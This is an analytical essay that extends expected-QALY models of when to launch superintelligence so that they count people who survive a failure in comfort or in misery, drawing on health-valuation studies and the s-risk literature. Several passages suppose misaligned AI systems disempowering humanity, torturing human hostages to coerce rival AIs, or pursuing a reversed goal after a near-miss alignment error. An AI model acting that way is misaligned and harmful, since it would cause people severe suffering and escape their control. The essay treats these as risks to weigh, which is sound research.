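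In the early 1960s, roughly a fifth to a quarter of Americans wanted to send troops to overthrow Fidel Castro's communist government in Cuba. *The Cuban Missile Crisis and U.S. Public Opinion* (Smith 2003) reports that 51 per cent thought an invasion would probably lead to all-out war with Russia. Only 19 per cent of that group supported an invasion, compared with 36 per cent of those who did not expect such a war. Cuba was another country, so they were not choosing between death and their own subjection, but the answers suggest that people were more careful when a particular decision might actually start a war than when they were only talking about one.

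Opinions of communism also changed. Smith's *American Attitudes Toward the Soviet Union and Communism* reports that the share of Americans who called it the worst kind of government rose from 44 per cent in 1973 to 61 per cent in 1982. Voorhoeve's *Pacifist-Neutralism in Western Europe* describes a movement against nuclear weapons that grew in Western Europe over much the same period, and 300,000 people demonstrated in Bonn in October 1981. A quality weight taken from a single poll would depend on the year and country of the poll.

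How people acted under communist rule is a useful check on what others said about it. Hundreds of millions lived under Stalin and Mao, and the great majority kept trying to stay alive, even in terrible years. Some people under communist rule risked death to leave, and at least 140 died at the Berlin Wall. Someone who would accept at most a 10 per cent risk of being shot dead in order to live in the West values life in the East at about 0.9 of life in the West.

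These people could hope, however, that the regime would soften or fall, and many lived to see it happen. They also had families to live for, who might have suffered if they had died or fled. Permanent rule by people who command AI would remove the hope of change, so life under it could deserve a lower weight than life under communism did, even if daily life were more comfortable.

Any average would also hide how much people disagree. Suppose that the British respondents who chose war gave life under communist rule a weight of 0, the same as death, and that those who chose Red gave it 0.6. The average among those who answered would be about 0.36, which none of them would accept for their own life.

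## Suffering worse than death and how it is scored

Cruel rulers or a badly flawed AI system might make people suffer so much that they would be better off dead. Each year of such a life needs a quality weight below zero. Health economists already measure negative weights for severe illness, but not for torture or captivity.

### Measuring weights below zero

In the standard time trade-off, people say how many years in full health would be just as good as ten years in a given condition. This doesn't work for a condition they think is worse than death, because the answer would have to be less than zero years. In *Introducing the composite time trade-off* (2013), Janssen, Oppe and colleagues tested a solution that later became standard for the EQ-5D questionnaire. The interviewer adds ten healthy years before the ten years in the condition, then asks how many healthy years followed by death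 would be just as good as all twenty.

Suppose a man answers four. If w is the weight of a bad year, then:

4 = 10 + 10w, so w = −0.6

In other words, he would give up six healthy years to avoid ten bad ones.

In the trial, 121 people in Rotterdam valued ten conditions. The worst, which included extreme pain and extreme anxiety or depression, got an average weight of only −0.10. But people disagreed sharply about how bad this condition would be, with answers clustering at 0 and −1.

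National scales turn such answers into a weight for every combination of problems on the questionnaire. *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues, 2026) presents a new UK scale based on interviews with 1,200 adults. The worst combination has a weight of −0.567 on this scale, compared with −0.594 on the old one. NICE confirmed in August 2026 that it would adopt the new scale, according to ABPI's *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*. The worst weight is −0.573 on the American scale, according to *Psychometric properties of the PROMIS Preference score (PROPr)*, and −1.026 on the scale in *Valuation of the EQ-5D-5L in Taiwan*.

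Taken literally, the new UK figure means that ten years of the worst health the questionnaire can describe would cancel out less than six years of perfect health.

The share of possible combinations scored as worse than death depends heavily on the method of measurement. *Valuing health‐related quality of life*, by Devlin, Shah and colleagues (2017), presents an earlier scale for England on which only 5.1 per cent were worse than death, compared with over a third on the old UK scale. NICE did not recommend the English scale, because of concerns about its data and modelling (NICE, *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update*, 2026).

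Most people in these studies are healthy and have to imagine being ill, but *States worse than death among hospitalized patients with serious illnesses* (Rubin, Buehler and Halpern, 2016) reports a survey of 180 hospital patients with illnesses such as advanced cancer, heart failure and severe lung disease. The patients rated several conditions on a five-point scale from "worse than death" to "much better than death". Many rated being confined to bed, confused all the time or dependent on a breathing machine as equal to or worse than death. Slightly more than half rated bowel and bladder incontinence that way, according to The Pennsylvania Gazette.

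Rubin warns against taking these answers literally. In CHIBE's *What Do Hospitalized Patients Say Would Be Worse Than Death?*, she notes that most of the patients did not have the conditions they were rating, and that people often adapt to things they once thought unbearable. A question about a single problem may also make people forget the rest of their lives. The surveys of people with locked-in syndrome support her caution, since most respondents rated their lives positively.

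Rubin's results are still good evidence that many seriously ill people consider some conditions worse than death. But the study did not measure how much worse, which a calculation would have to include.

### Why the scales stop near −1

The time trade-off interviews measure how much worse than death people consider a condition, but only down to a weight of −1. Someone who would rather die today than live through the ten healthy years and the ten bad ones has given up all the healthy years on offer. The interviewer records −1, even if the person would have given up more. *New methods for modelling EQ‐5D‐5L value sets* therefore recommends reading −1 as "−1 or lower". The Taiwanese study did this, so its scale could extend slightly below −1. About 13 per cent of its answers were exactly −1.

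The lowest possible weight depends on how many healthy years and how much time in the bad condition the interviewer offers. An earlier trial used ten healthy years and five years in the bad condition, which allowed weights as low as −2. About 11 per cent of respondents put the worst condition below −1. With ten healthy years and five weeks in the bad condition, the lowest possible weight would be about −100.

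Older studies allowed very low weights for conditions worse than death, then rescaled them. In *Canadian Valuation of EQ-5D Health States* (Bansback, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2012), people who thought a condition was worse than death said how many healthy years would have to follow a period of it to make the whole no worse than dying at once. Someone who wanted nine years and nine months of health to make up for three months in the condition gave it a weight of −39. The researchers then rescaled all the negative weights, as most earlier studies had done, which turned −39 into −0.975. The same formula turns −3 into −0.75 and −30 into −0.97, so a condition that people consider ten times as bad looks only slightly worse.

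Some people also refuse to rate any condition below zero, meaning worse than death. In *A new method for valuing health*, 18 of 76 people never chose immediate death over living for ten years in any of the conditions they were shown. Fourteen of those 18 could not think of any health problem so bad that they would rather die than live with it for ten years.

These limits do little harm in ordinary health economics, where extreme and lasting agony is rare and doctors can usually relieve it. They matter much more for torture. Imagine a prisoner whose captors will shoot her tomorrow. She could try to escape, with a 90 per cent chance of 40 good years. If she fails, her captors will torture her for a year and then kill her. If she finds it impossible to choose between escaping and being shot, and cares only about the average result, then:

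0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × w = 0, so w = −360

If she were equally torn at a 50 per cent chance of capture, the weight would be −40. Many people would probably try to escape in both cases, which implies a less extreme weight. But the national scales don't rule out −40 or −360, because no interviewer offered a choice that could reveal weights that low.

Very long suffering causes a different problem, because QALYs assume that a year in a given condition is worth the same whether the condition lasts one year or fifty. Peasgood, Carlton and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding decision-making strategies in discrete choice experiment tasks when valuing health states*, interviewed 21 Australian adults about choices involving health conditions of different durations. Almost half would accept a very bad condition for a while but preferred a shorter time in it to a longer one. The longest they would accept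 ranged from three months to two years.

No single weight can represent such a person's preferences, because a weight above zero implies that they should want the condition to last as long as possible, and a weight below zero implies that they should prefer death to even a week of it. Some may have wanted the first few weeks only to say goodbye and put their affairs in order. Even so, their answers suggest that a century of misery could be much more than ten times as bad as a decade of it, though the interviews covered periods of no more than 20 years.

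### Cruelty, threats and near misses

An AI system that ignored people would be unlikely to cause them centuries of suffering, because they would either look after themselves or die. Suffering that long requires someone or something that keeps people alive and either wants them to suffer or does not care that they do.

One cause of suffering worse than death is deliberate cruelty. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, think active sadism is fairly rare today but point out that the Romans watched gladiators for entertainment and that many people still want criminals to suffer. A ruler with advanced medicine could keep prisoners alive indefinitely to punish them, or heal torture victims so the torture could continue. Sotala and Gloor also consider an apparently generous arrangement in which an AI system gives everyone now alive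 a planet or galaxy to run as they like. Without further rules, some owners would almost certainly be cruel to whoever lived there.

Even rulers who are not sadists might try to inflict eternal torment if they believed, as many religious people have, that it is a just punishment. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* warns that AI which faithfully followed society's present values could preserve and amplify their flaws. If those values include a desire for harsh punishment, solving alignment would not remove this danger.

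Cruelty of this kind would probably fall on particular people, such as opponents, prisoners or a hated minority. If it fell on one person in a thousand, eight million people would suffer a fate worse than death.

AI systems might also hurt people to coerce each other. Suppose two powerful systems are fighting over resources, and one cares about people. The other could threaten to torture people unless its rival gave way. If the rival refused, the system that made the threat might carry it out to make its future threats credible. Sotala and Gloor describe this kind of extortion, mainly with newly created minds as the victims. They also warn that an AI system designed to reduce suffering would give its rivals a reason to cause suffering.

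If AI systems care slightly about people, that might be enough to keep those people alive, but it would also make them worth taking hostage. However, systems that are good at bargaining might avoid carrying out threats that harm both sides, or might commit in advance to ignoring threats. A system making threats might also use newly created digital minds as hostages instead, because they might require fewer resources than eight billion human bodies, unless the system it was threatening cared specifically about people now alive.

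The remaining possibility is a near miss, in which developers almost succeed in giving an AI system good values. On the website Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik gives the extreme example of a system that has a perfect description of what people value but produces the worst world it can because a single error reverses its goal. He calls this a toy example and hopes it is unrealistic, since developers could check for such errors.

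A smaller version of this happened in 2016, when an aide on Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign described a fraudulent email as "legitimate" when he meant to write "illegitimate", and hackers got into the account of the campaign's chairman. The aide's message was dangerous because it was so close to the correct one, whereas a meaningless reply would have done no harm.

In a milder near miss, the suffering is a side effect. Tomasik imagines a system that tries to fill the universe with happy creatures but has a mistaken concept of happiness, and so creates ones with severe depression or anxiety. An equivalent for people alive today would be a system that tried to keep everyone alive as long as possible but ignored how they felt and whether they wanted to go on living.

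Sotala and Gloor add that a system might learn real human values but give some too much importance. In Victorian London, some people opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because it might cause improper dreams, which they thought worse than the pain. A system that learned its priorities from them could allow a lot of suffering for the sake of propriety.

Near misses would be rare if developers made no attempt to align AI and would not occur if they succeeded perfectly, so the risk of a near miss is highest somewhere in between. Tomasik does not conclude that near misses are more dangerous overall than complete failures, because a system that shared most of our values might at least avoid causing the worst kinds of agony, which an indifferent system would have no reason to avoid.

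### Living people and other minds

Most of this literature is about s-risks, which Sotala and Gloor define as risks of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond all the suffering on Earth so far. In Bostrom's 2002 scheme, the worst risks were "terminal". His 2013 version had room for a worse category, "hellish", but gave no examples. Sotala and Gloor supply some. A hellish outcome for one person might be prolonged torture followed by death, and for humanity it would be a world in which almost everyone suffers this way.

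But they and other writers on s-risks mostly worry about beings that do not yet exist. Their examples include worker programs that feel pain, detailed simulations with conscious inhabitants, and computer games full of characters that can suffer. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* also mentions that people might spread wild animals through space without considering how much the animals suffer.

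None of these examples has to involve anyone alive today. Humans could live happily for centuries while their computers ran trillions of miserable simulations. That would be terrible on most moral views, but it would count as a success in a calculation limited to people now alive. Scanned brains are a borderline case, since some people would regard a digital copy of themselves as a continuation of their own life and so would have reason to fear its suffering.

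People can also suffer fates worse than death without there being an s-risk. If a dictator tortured a million people for 20 years, each of them might suffer a fate worse than death, but the total suffering would be too small to count as an s-risk. So someone who thinks s-risks are very unlikely could still have good reason to include fates worse than death in the calculation.

### How likely such fates are

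Published probability estimates are scarce and very weak. Sotala and Gloor say s-risks are about as likely as extinction but give no number. The Center on Long-Term Risk's guide calls the worst s-risks "much less likely" than extinction. The disagreement is striking because Sotala and Gloor worked for the same organisation under an earlier name, although the guide's remark covers only the worst cases.

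Vladimir Nesov guesses that there is a 1 per cent chance of a future seriously at odds with what people want, but such a future need not involve suffering. Tomasik's essay uses the figure of one in a million only to illustrate an argument. Neither figure is an estimate of the chance that someone now alive will suffer a fate worse than death.

One could estimate the risk of torment by multiplying probabilities. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a small group gains permanent power and a 20 per cent chance that such a group is cruel, and suppose a cruel group would torment 5 per cent of the population. The average person's risk of being tormented is then 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05, or one in a thousand. These inputs are invented, and reasonable people could choose values several times larger or smaller for each.

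The uncertainty about the weight matters just as much. Suppose there is also a 20 per cent risk of death, and that survivors live equally long whether they are happy or miserable. A one-in-a-thousand risk of misery adds almost nothing to the danger of a launch if the weight is −1, but at −360 it adds more than the risk of death does.

The best reason to think there is only a small chance of such suffering is that AI has no use for human pain. Nesov makes this point about misaligned systems. Sotala and Gloor discuss Ben West's similar argument that people are generally "not evil, just lazy" and are cruel mostly when cruelty is the easiest way to get something else. Almost nobody wants the future to go badly for its own sake, so most powerful people and systems will be pursuing other goals.

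This is a strong argument against expecting suffering as a by-product of work. It does not apply to threats, where pain is useful, or to punishment, where pain is the purpose. It also assumes that systems pursue the goals we meant to give them, so it is less reassuring about near misses, where those goals are slightly wrong. Sotala and Gloor reply more generally that having the means to end suffering does not guarantee that anyone will use them. They note that an estimated 795 million people were going hungry while a third of all food was wasted.

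Hunger is a good example of neglect but a weak example of suffering that lasts for centuries, because hungry people do not live that long. Lasting misery requires an unusual combination of motives, which is a reason to consider it less likely than either death or comfortable disempowerment. The chance is still not zero, since torturers and hostage-takers throughout history have kept their victims alive on purpose.

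People might also adapt to suffering. Sotala and Gloor cite research in which people living in the slums of Calcutta were more satisfied with their lives than outsiders might expect. However, these people had children, marriages and prayer to enjoy. A torturer could take such things away, and could also change the treatment after noticing that a victim was adapting.

### Long lives make bad outcomes longer

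Until now, death has limited how much anyone can suffer, because torturers and victims all die within about a century, and some people escape earlier. Several countries allow people with terrible illnesses to choose to die, which Sotala and Gloor take as evidence that some lives are worse than death for the people living them. An AI system or ruler that controlled everyone's medicine could cure old age and also take away the choice to die.

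Someone who spends an ordinary 40 years in misery at a weight of −1 has a total of −40 QALYs. Over the 1,400 years in Bostrom's model, the total is −1,400, compared with +1,400 for a successful launch at today's quality of life. Anyone who counts 1,400 years after a success therefore needs a reason to count fewer after a failure.

There are some good reasons to doubt that people would live very long in most kinds of bad outcome. Wars between AI systems would destroy hospitals, and rulers might keep the best medicine for themselves. These reasons don't apply to deliberate punishment or to a system that preserves life however bad it is, so some of the unluckiest people would live longest. Discounting also makes the extra centuries matter less, so that they less than double the loss. If the yearly risk of death is constant, as in Bostrom's model, and the discount rate is 3 per cent, a life expectancy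 of 40 years at a quality of −1 is worth about −18 QALYs today, and one of 1,400 years is worth about −33.

Longer lives would also give victims more time to recover. Suppose a cruel regime has a 1 per cent chance of falling each year, and everyone who outlives it returns to a good life. With a life expectancy of 1,400 years, people would average about 93 years of suffering and 1,307 good years. In a sum of QALYs, this is worse than death only if each year under the regime has a weight below −14. With a discount rate of 3 per cent, the threshold rises to about −0.33, because the suffering comes first.

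Many people would deny that later centuries of happiness can make up for 93 years of torture. Sotala and Gloor list this view among several common moral intuitions. On that view, such a launch would not be worthwhile for the victims even if they might later recover.

### Whether such fates are too exotic to count

An online reader of Bostrom's 2026 paper assumed he left out s-risks because they were among the "arcane" subjects he set aside. The reader suggested that the subject would seem much less strange if framed as what happens if your political enemies win forever. Governments and AI companies already worry about this when they discuss competition between the United States and China.

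The case for leaving out fates worse than death is strongest for the ideas central to the s-risk literature. Bostrom's list of arcane subjects includes digital minds with moral status and trade between superintelligences. Suffering simulations fall under the first, and threats between AI systems are close to the second. An AI with a reversed goal that produces the worst possible world is also hard to call an everyday concern.

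Torture by a government is not on the list. It is unfamiliar here only in that it could last for centuries, because of the medicine Bostrom assumes. Negative weights are not exotic either, since the British health service has long used a scale that includes them.

A better reason for leaving out fates worse than death is that nobody knows what numbers to use. If torture can be assigned as low a value as anyone likes, a tiny and speculative chance of it could outweigh everything else and rule out any launch. The same reasoning would rule out many ordinary activities, because people already face some risk of torture, including from regimes that might arise without superintelligence. A fair calculation should count only the risk that a launch adds and subtract any that it removes.

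Rubin noticed a similar problem in hospitals, where researchers concentrate on death partly because it is easy to measure. She thinks they should pay more attention to states worse than death, even though these are subjective and hard to quantify. Leaving such states out of a calculation about AI assigns them a probability of zero, which is also a guess and is certainly too low. It is better to include at least cruelty by human rulers, try a wide range of weights and probabilities, and see whether the answer changes.

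## Recalculating the acceptable risk and the best delay

Bostrom's formulas give every failed launch a value of zero because they assume that everyone dies. With small changes, the formulas can also cover failures that people survive, in comfort or in misery. The calculations below extend the formulas to outcomes that his paper leaves out. Their inputs are illustrative unless a source is named.

### Measuring each outcome against success

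Let C be the value to the average person of life after a successful launch. In the baseline, C is 1,400 QALYs, or 1,400 years at a quality weight of 1. Let V be the value of life after a particular kind of failure. Someone who gets V instead of C loses (C − V)/C of the value of success.

| Life after the launch | V, in QALYs | Share of success lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 comfortable years without power, at a weight of 0.9 | 1,260 | 0.1 |
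| 40 years without power, at a weight of 1 | 40 | 0.97 |
| Immediate death | 0 | 1 |
| 1,400 years of misery, at a weight of −1 | −1,400 | 2 |
| 1,400 years of misery, at a weight of −10 | −14,000 | 11 |

The effective risk, H, is the chance of each bad outcome multiplied by the share of success lost in it, then added up:

H = p₁(C − V₁)/C + p₂(C − V₂)/C + …

Suppose that a launch carries a 10 per cent chance of death, a 10 per cent chance of the comfortable life in the first row, and a 1 per cent chance of the misery in the last row. Then:

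H = (0.10 × 1) + (0.10 × 0.1) + (0.01 × 11) = 0.22

This launch is as bad for the average person, in expected QALYs, as one with a 22 per cent chance of killing everyone and no other danger. Half of the effective risk comes from the 1 per cent chance of misery, and hardly any comes from comfortable disempowerment. Effective risk can exceed 100 per cent because it is not a probability, and a launch above that level is worse than certain death.

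To see when launching is better than never launching, write P for the total chance of catastrophe. The expected value of a launch is the chance of success times C, plus the chance of each failure times its V:

(1 − P)C + p₁V₁ + p₂V₂ + … = C − p₁(C − V₁) − p₂(C − V₂) − … = C(1 − H)

Never launching is worth 40 QALYs, so launching is better if 1,400 × (1 − H) is more than 40, which requires H to be below 0.971. This matches Bostrom's figure of 97 per cent. The two rules are identical when death is the only possible harm, because effective risk is then the chance of death.

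### Launching now or never

Suppose that nine in ten catastrophes kill everyone, and the tenth leaves people in misery for as long as a success would have lasted. If each year of misery is ten times as bad as a year of success is good, the tenth catastrophe is 11 times as bad as death, because people lose the success as well as suffering the misery. The average catastrophe is then (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 11) = 2 times as bad as death. Effective risk is therefore twice the chance of catastrophe, and the break-even risk falls from 97 per cent to about 49 per cent.

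The result depends heavily on how bad the misery is and how often it happens.

| Weight of a year of misery | Break-even risk if 1 catastrophe in 10 leads to misery | Break-even risk if 1 in 100 does |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 88% | 96% |
| −10 | 49% | 88% |
| −100 | 9% | 49% |
| −360 | 3% | 21% |

The last weight is implied by the prisoner who thought being shot and a 10 per cent risk of a year's torture were equally bad. At a weight of −1, roughly the lowest value on health economists' scales, misery makes little difference to the answer, so anyone who takes the weight for torture from those scales will conclude that misery can be ignored.

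*Critique my Model*, an earlier attempt to estimate in QALYs what advanced AI is worth to a completely selfish person, did allow for outcomes below zero. Its 90 per cent range ran from about −300 to 1,600 QALYs. A later note calls the model somewhat outdated. Its creator assumed that bad outcomes were much less likely and much less intense than good ones, and thought it would be "incredibly significant" if this were wrong. The assumption about intensity matters because if no outcome is further below zero than success is above it, nobody can lose more than twice the value of success, so the break-even risk cannot fall below 49 per cent however common misery is.

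The loss would also be limited if people could escape suffering by dying. *Possible divergence in AGI risk tolerance* describes a 55-year-old who can have advanced AI today at a 50 per cent risk of extinction, or in 70 years at a 1 per cent risk. Out of pure self-interest, this person might take the gamble. A serious risk of extreme suffering could change their mind, but they might believe they would see it coming and could end their life first. If everyone could do that, no outcome would be much worse than death, and the break-even risk would return to 97 per cent. If only half of those facing misery could, the break-even risk would be 65 per cent in the one-in-ten example at a weight of −10. People whose captors wanted to keep them alive would be in the most danger and the least able to escape.

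The same method can be used to test Bostrom's suggestion that people might tolerate even a 100 per cent chance of misaligned superintelligence, since many could survive it. If misalignment is certain, half of humanity dies, and the other half live for 1,400 comfortable years at a weight of 0.9, the effective risk is 55 per cent and launching is still better than never launching. But if more than about 8 per cent of the survivors live in misery, with a weight of −10, the effective risk rises above 97 per cent and launching is worse.

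### Choosing a date

If safety work reduces the chance of every bad outcome at the same yearly rate, effective risk falls at that rate too. The expected value of launching after t years is then:

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − H₀e^(−rt)) × C

Here H₀ is the effective risk of launching today. The equation is the same as Bostrom's, with H₀ where he has p₀, so the best delay changes in the same way:

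t* = (1/r) × ln[H₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Bostrom's appendix also has a version that allows for discounting and for differences in quality of life. With effective risk in place of the risk of death, it gives the level at which to launch:

H* = (m₀ + ρ)/(m₀ + ρ + r) × (1 − A/C)

A is the value of life without a launch, and both A and C now include any discounting. The first factor is Bostrom's limit for an infinitely good success, and the second is the break-even risk for launching now or never. In the baseline, they are 0.192 and 0.971, which multiply to the familiar 18.6 per cent.

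If launching AI today carried a 20 per cent chance of death and a 30 per cent chance of permanent disempowerment, and both risks fell by 10 per cent a year, the best delay would depend on how good life after disempowerment would be.

| Value of disempowerment | Effective risk today | Best delay | Chance of any catastrophe at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same as success | 20% | 0.7 years | 47% |
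| Half as good as success | 35% | 6.0 years | 27% |
| The same as death | 50% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| As far below zero as half of success is above it | 65% | 11.9 years | 14% |

In the bottom row, the first year of waiting removes 6.5 points of effective risk. About 2.5 per cent of people die during that year, but a launch would have given them only 35 per cent of the value of success on average, so their deaths are a loss equivalent to 0.9 points. In the top row, a year's wait removes 2 points of risk but loses 2 points through deaths, which is why eight months is enough.

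The launch takes place at an effective risk of 18.6 per cent in every row, but the corresponding chance of catastrophe varies widely. People who would be content without power should accept a nearly even chance of catastrophe at launch, since most of those catastrophes would do them no harm, while people who would find such a life worse than death should wait until the chance is about one in seven.

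How much the choice of value matters also depends on how quickly safety improves. The next table gives the best delay for the same starting risks.

| Yearly fall in risk | Same as success | Half as good | Same as death | Half of success below zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | None |
| 5% | None | 1.8 years | 8.8 years | 13.9 years |
| 10% | 0.7 years | 6.0 years | 9.4 years | 11.9 years |
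| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.4 years | 3.9 years | 4.3 years |

When safety improves by only 1 per cent a year, waiting achieves so little that people should launch at once at any effective risk below 69 per cent. When it improves by 50 per cent a year, a delay of a few years is enough in every case. The value of life without power matters most at rates in between. At 5 per cent a year, the best choice is to launch now or in 14 years, depending on that value.

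### Two errors in counting survivors

Putting only the chance of death into Bostrom's formula biases the result towards speed whenever people who survive a failure are worse off than they would be after a success. In the example, it gives a delay of 0.7 years. The correct delay is 6.0 years if disempowerment is half as good as success, and 11.9 years if its value is minus half that of success.

Treating the whole 50 per cent as a risk of death is a different mistake, and gives a delay of 9.4 years. That is more than three years too long if disempowerment is half as good as success, and two and a half years too short in the below-zero case. Counting survivors as dead makes the calculated delay too long if their lives are better than death, and too short if they are worse.

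Paul Christiano's estimates, which *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* sets out, show how far apart these methods can be. Christiano gives a 20 per cent chance that most people die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. He gives a 46 per cent chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future in the same period. As a simplification, treat the 20 per cent as a risk of death for everyone and the other 26 points as survival in a spoiled future. If risk falls by 10 per cent a year, the best delay is:

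- eight months, counting only the deaths
- 8.6 years, counting the whole 46 per cent as deaths
- 1.8 years, if survivors' lives are 90 per cent as good as success
- 5.4 years, if they are half as good
- 10.9 years, if they are as far below zero as half of success is above.

A future that humanity has messed up could still be pleasant for people alive today, so the 1.8-year answer is a real possibility.

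Most published risk figures do not separate death from other harms. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence (2025)* quotes two estimates whose wording does not specify that everyone dies. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio gives a 20 per cent chance that AI "turns out catastrophic", and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gives a 10 to 25 per cent chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization".

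If Bengio's 20 per cent is treated as a risk of death, the formula gives a delay of eight months. But suppose that only half of these catastrophes kill people. If the other half leave people with lives half as good as they would have after success, the effective risk is 15 per cent and the formula gives no delay. If those lives are instead worse than death, by half as much as life after success is better than death, the effective risk is 25 per cent and the best delay is 2.8 years.

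*Are we Doomed to an AI Race? (2026)*, which models whether self-interested countries would agree to a moratorium, uses a 15 per cent risk that covers both extinction and permanent loss of human control. It reports that median forecasts of extinction alone are often around 5 per cent. If 5 points of the risk are extinction and the other 10 are survival without control, the formula favours an immediate launch unless the survivors' lives are, on average, more than about a third as far below zero as lives after a success are above it. Counting these survivors as dead therefore doesn't change the decision unless many of them are miserable.

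*Against If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* puts the chance of misaligned AI "killing or disempowering everyone" at 2.6 per cent. At that level of risk, any delay would be worthwhile only if the average catastrophe were at least about seven times as bad as death.

So the important question about a combined figure is whether its survivors would on average be better or worse off than dead. Suppose that most of them live comfortably at a weight of 0.9, the rest live in misery, and everyone lives equally long. The average falls below zero once the miserable make up:

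- 47 per cent of survivors, if the weight of misery is −1
- 8 per cent, if it is −10
- 0.25 per cent, or one in 400, if it is −360.

Someone who expects a misaligned system to spare people out of mild concern would probably expect the share of survivors who are miserable to be lower than all but the last of these figures. Counting those survivors as dead would then overstate the danger. The share could reach 8 per cent much more easily under a cruel dictator.

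### Longer lives and worse misery

A reader of Bostrom's paper complained that a life expectancy of 1,400 years seemed arbitrary, and that with a million or a billion years, an immediate launch would come out best under all but extreme assumptions. Bostrom agreed that the number was somewhat arbitrary, but pointed out that his fuller models, which include discounting, do not give this result. The simple timing model does not give it either. With a 50 per cent risk of death that falls by 10 per cent a year, raising life expectancy from 1,400 years to a billion shortens the best delay only from 9.4 to 9.1 years.

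Longer lives make just as little difference when the bad outcomes last longer too. If C and V both grow tenfold, the share of success lost in each outcome stays the same, and so does the effective risk. When one catastrophe in ten leads to misery at −10, making both success and misery last 14,000 years instead of 1,400 raises the break-even risk only from 48.6 to 49.9 per cent. The longest delay in the disempowerment example falls from 11.9 to 11.6 years.

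Lengthening only success or only misery has a much larger effect on the break-even risk. It is 91 per cent if success lasts 14,000 years and misery 1,400, and 9 per cent if those durations are swapped.

Making success better has the same effect as making it longer. Suppose life after a success is ten times as good as life now, as in one of Bostrom's cases. Misery at −10 is then only as far below zero as success is above it, and the break-even risk is again 91 per cent. But if superintelligence could make life ten times as good, it might also be able to make misery ten times as bad, which would return the break-even risk to about 50 per cent.

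A very good success also makes comfortable disempowerment look worse by comparison. With a weight of 0.9, disempowerment falls 91 per cent short of a success with a weight of 10, so it is almost as bad as death in the calculation. In the example with a 20 per cent chance of death and a 30 per cent chance of disempowerment, the best delay would be 8.6 years. If the AI shared most of the improvement with powerless people, so that their lives were 90 per cent as good as success, the best delay would be 1.8 years.

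The 19.2 per cent limit on the risk at launch restricts the effect of improvements in success, but no such limit applies to worse misery. If a launch carries a 20 per cent risk of death and no other harm, the best delay is eight months. Adding a one-in-a-thousand chance of misery at a weight of −360 raises the effective risk to 56 per cent and the delay to 10.5 years.

Even so, the prospect of extreme misery never makes it best to abandon the launch in this timing model. When risk falls by 10 per cent a year, each doubling of effective risk adds 6.6 years to the best delay. An effective risk of 1,000 per cent, ten times as bad as certain death, leads to a delay of 38 years, by which time about 61 per cent of the people now alive would have died. The delay is finite only because the model assumes that every danger keeps shrinking for as long as people wait. If the risk of cruel rule stopped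 falling, no amount of waiting would make a severe enough risk acceptable.

### Which assumptions matter most

The length of survivors' lives often matters more than their comfort. In the example, if powerless people live for 1,400 years at a weight of 0.9, the best delay is 2.0 years. If they have excellent lives at a weight of 1 but die after an ordinary 40 years, the best delay is 9.2 years, almost the same as if they had died at the launch, because 40 years is so short compared with 1,400. An AI system that left people free and happy but gave them no new medicine would therefore count as a disaster in this calculation, even though their lives would be no shorter than if nobody had launched it.

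Discounting makes this result less extreme. At a rate of 3 per cent a year, an ordinary lifespan is worth 56 per cent as much as a successful one, and the best delay is 7.5 years, compared with 11.3 years if those people are counted as dead. Discounting also makes misery matter more in the choice between launching now and never launching, because it makes the benefit of launching much smaller. If one catastrophe in ten leads to misery at −10, the break-even risk falls from 49 to 22 per cent.

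The delays also depend on the constant death rate of 2.5 per cent a year. At a rate of 1 per cent, each delay in the 10 per cent row becomes about eight years longer, so the gaps between the columns stay the same.

By contrast, adding fates worse than death in a world without superintelligence to the formulas makes little difference. If 1 per cent of people would spend their remaining 40 years at a weight of −10 even without superintelligence, the effective risk at which launching now is as good as never launching rises only from 97.1 to 97.5 per cent.

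Underestimating how bad disempowerment would be loses more expected QALYs than overestimating it. Suppose that developers assume disempowerment is as good as success and launch after eight months, but its value is actually minus half that of success. The average person then gets about 544 expected QALYs, 313 fewer than the 857 under the best plan. If developers make the opposite mistake and wait 11.9 years when disempowerment is actually as good as success, the average person gets about 991 instead of 1,121, a loss of 130.

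People who cannot decide between such values can use their average, which is all that expected QALYs depend on. Someone who finds these two equally likely should use an effective risk of 42.5 per cent, halfway between 20 and 65 per cent, which makes the best delay 7.8 years. Averaging can give a remote chance of very severe misery as much influence as a much more likely but milder harm, and some people would want to give it more.

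## Risk aversion, priority for the worst off, and consent

Adding up expected QALYs treats a gamble as worth its average result. Many people do not choose that way when they could lose everything, and many also care about who bears the losses. Others object that nobody has asked the people whose lives are at stake.

### Extra years that count for less

Few people would accept a coin flip that doubles their remaining years on heads and kills them on tails. Bostrom allows for this with a utility function, which converts QALYs into a score for how much they matter to the person:

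u(x) = x^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

Here x is a person's total of discounted QALYs, and γ sets how quickly extra QALYs lose value. If γ is 0, every QALY counts the same. Bostrom's main value for γ is 0.26, which he takes from studies of how people value longer and shorter lives. At that value, doubling someone's QALYs raises the score by only 67 per cent, so they would need about a 60 per cent chance of winning to take the bet.

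This makes people moderately more cautious. Suppose life after a success is twice as good as life now, the discount rate is 3 per cent, and the risk of death starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year. The best delay under Bostrom's formulas then rises from 6.7 to about 8.4 years. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, the break-even risk falls from 72 to 61 per cent.

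The function cannot represent a fate worse than death. For a total of −65 QALYs, it would give (−65)^0.74, which is not a real number, just as −1 has no real square root. The problem does not arise in Bostrom's paper, where nobody's total falls below zero.

One could avoid negative numbers by measuring everything from the worst possible outcome. If that outcome is 1,400 years at a quality weight of −10, or about −326 discounted QALYs, the curve becomes almost straight over the range of ordinary lives. In the original function, one more QALY matters 39 per cent more to someone who has 18 than to someone who has 65. With the new starting point, it matters only 3 per cent more, so most of the caution that the studies found disappears.

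Bostrom also tries an exponential function, as a check on the first one:

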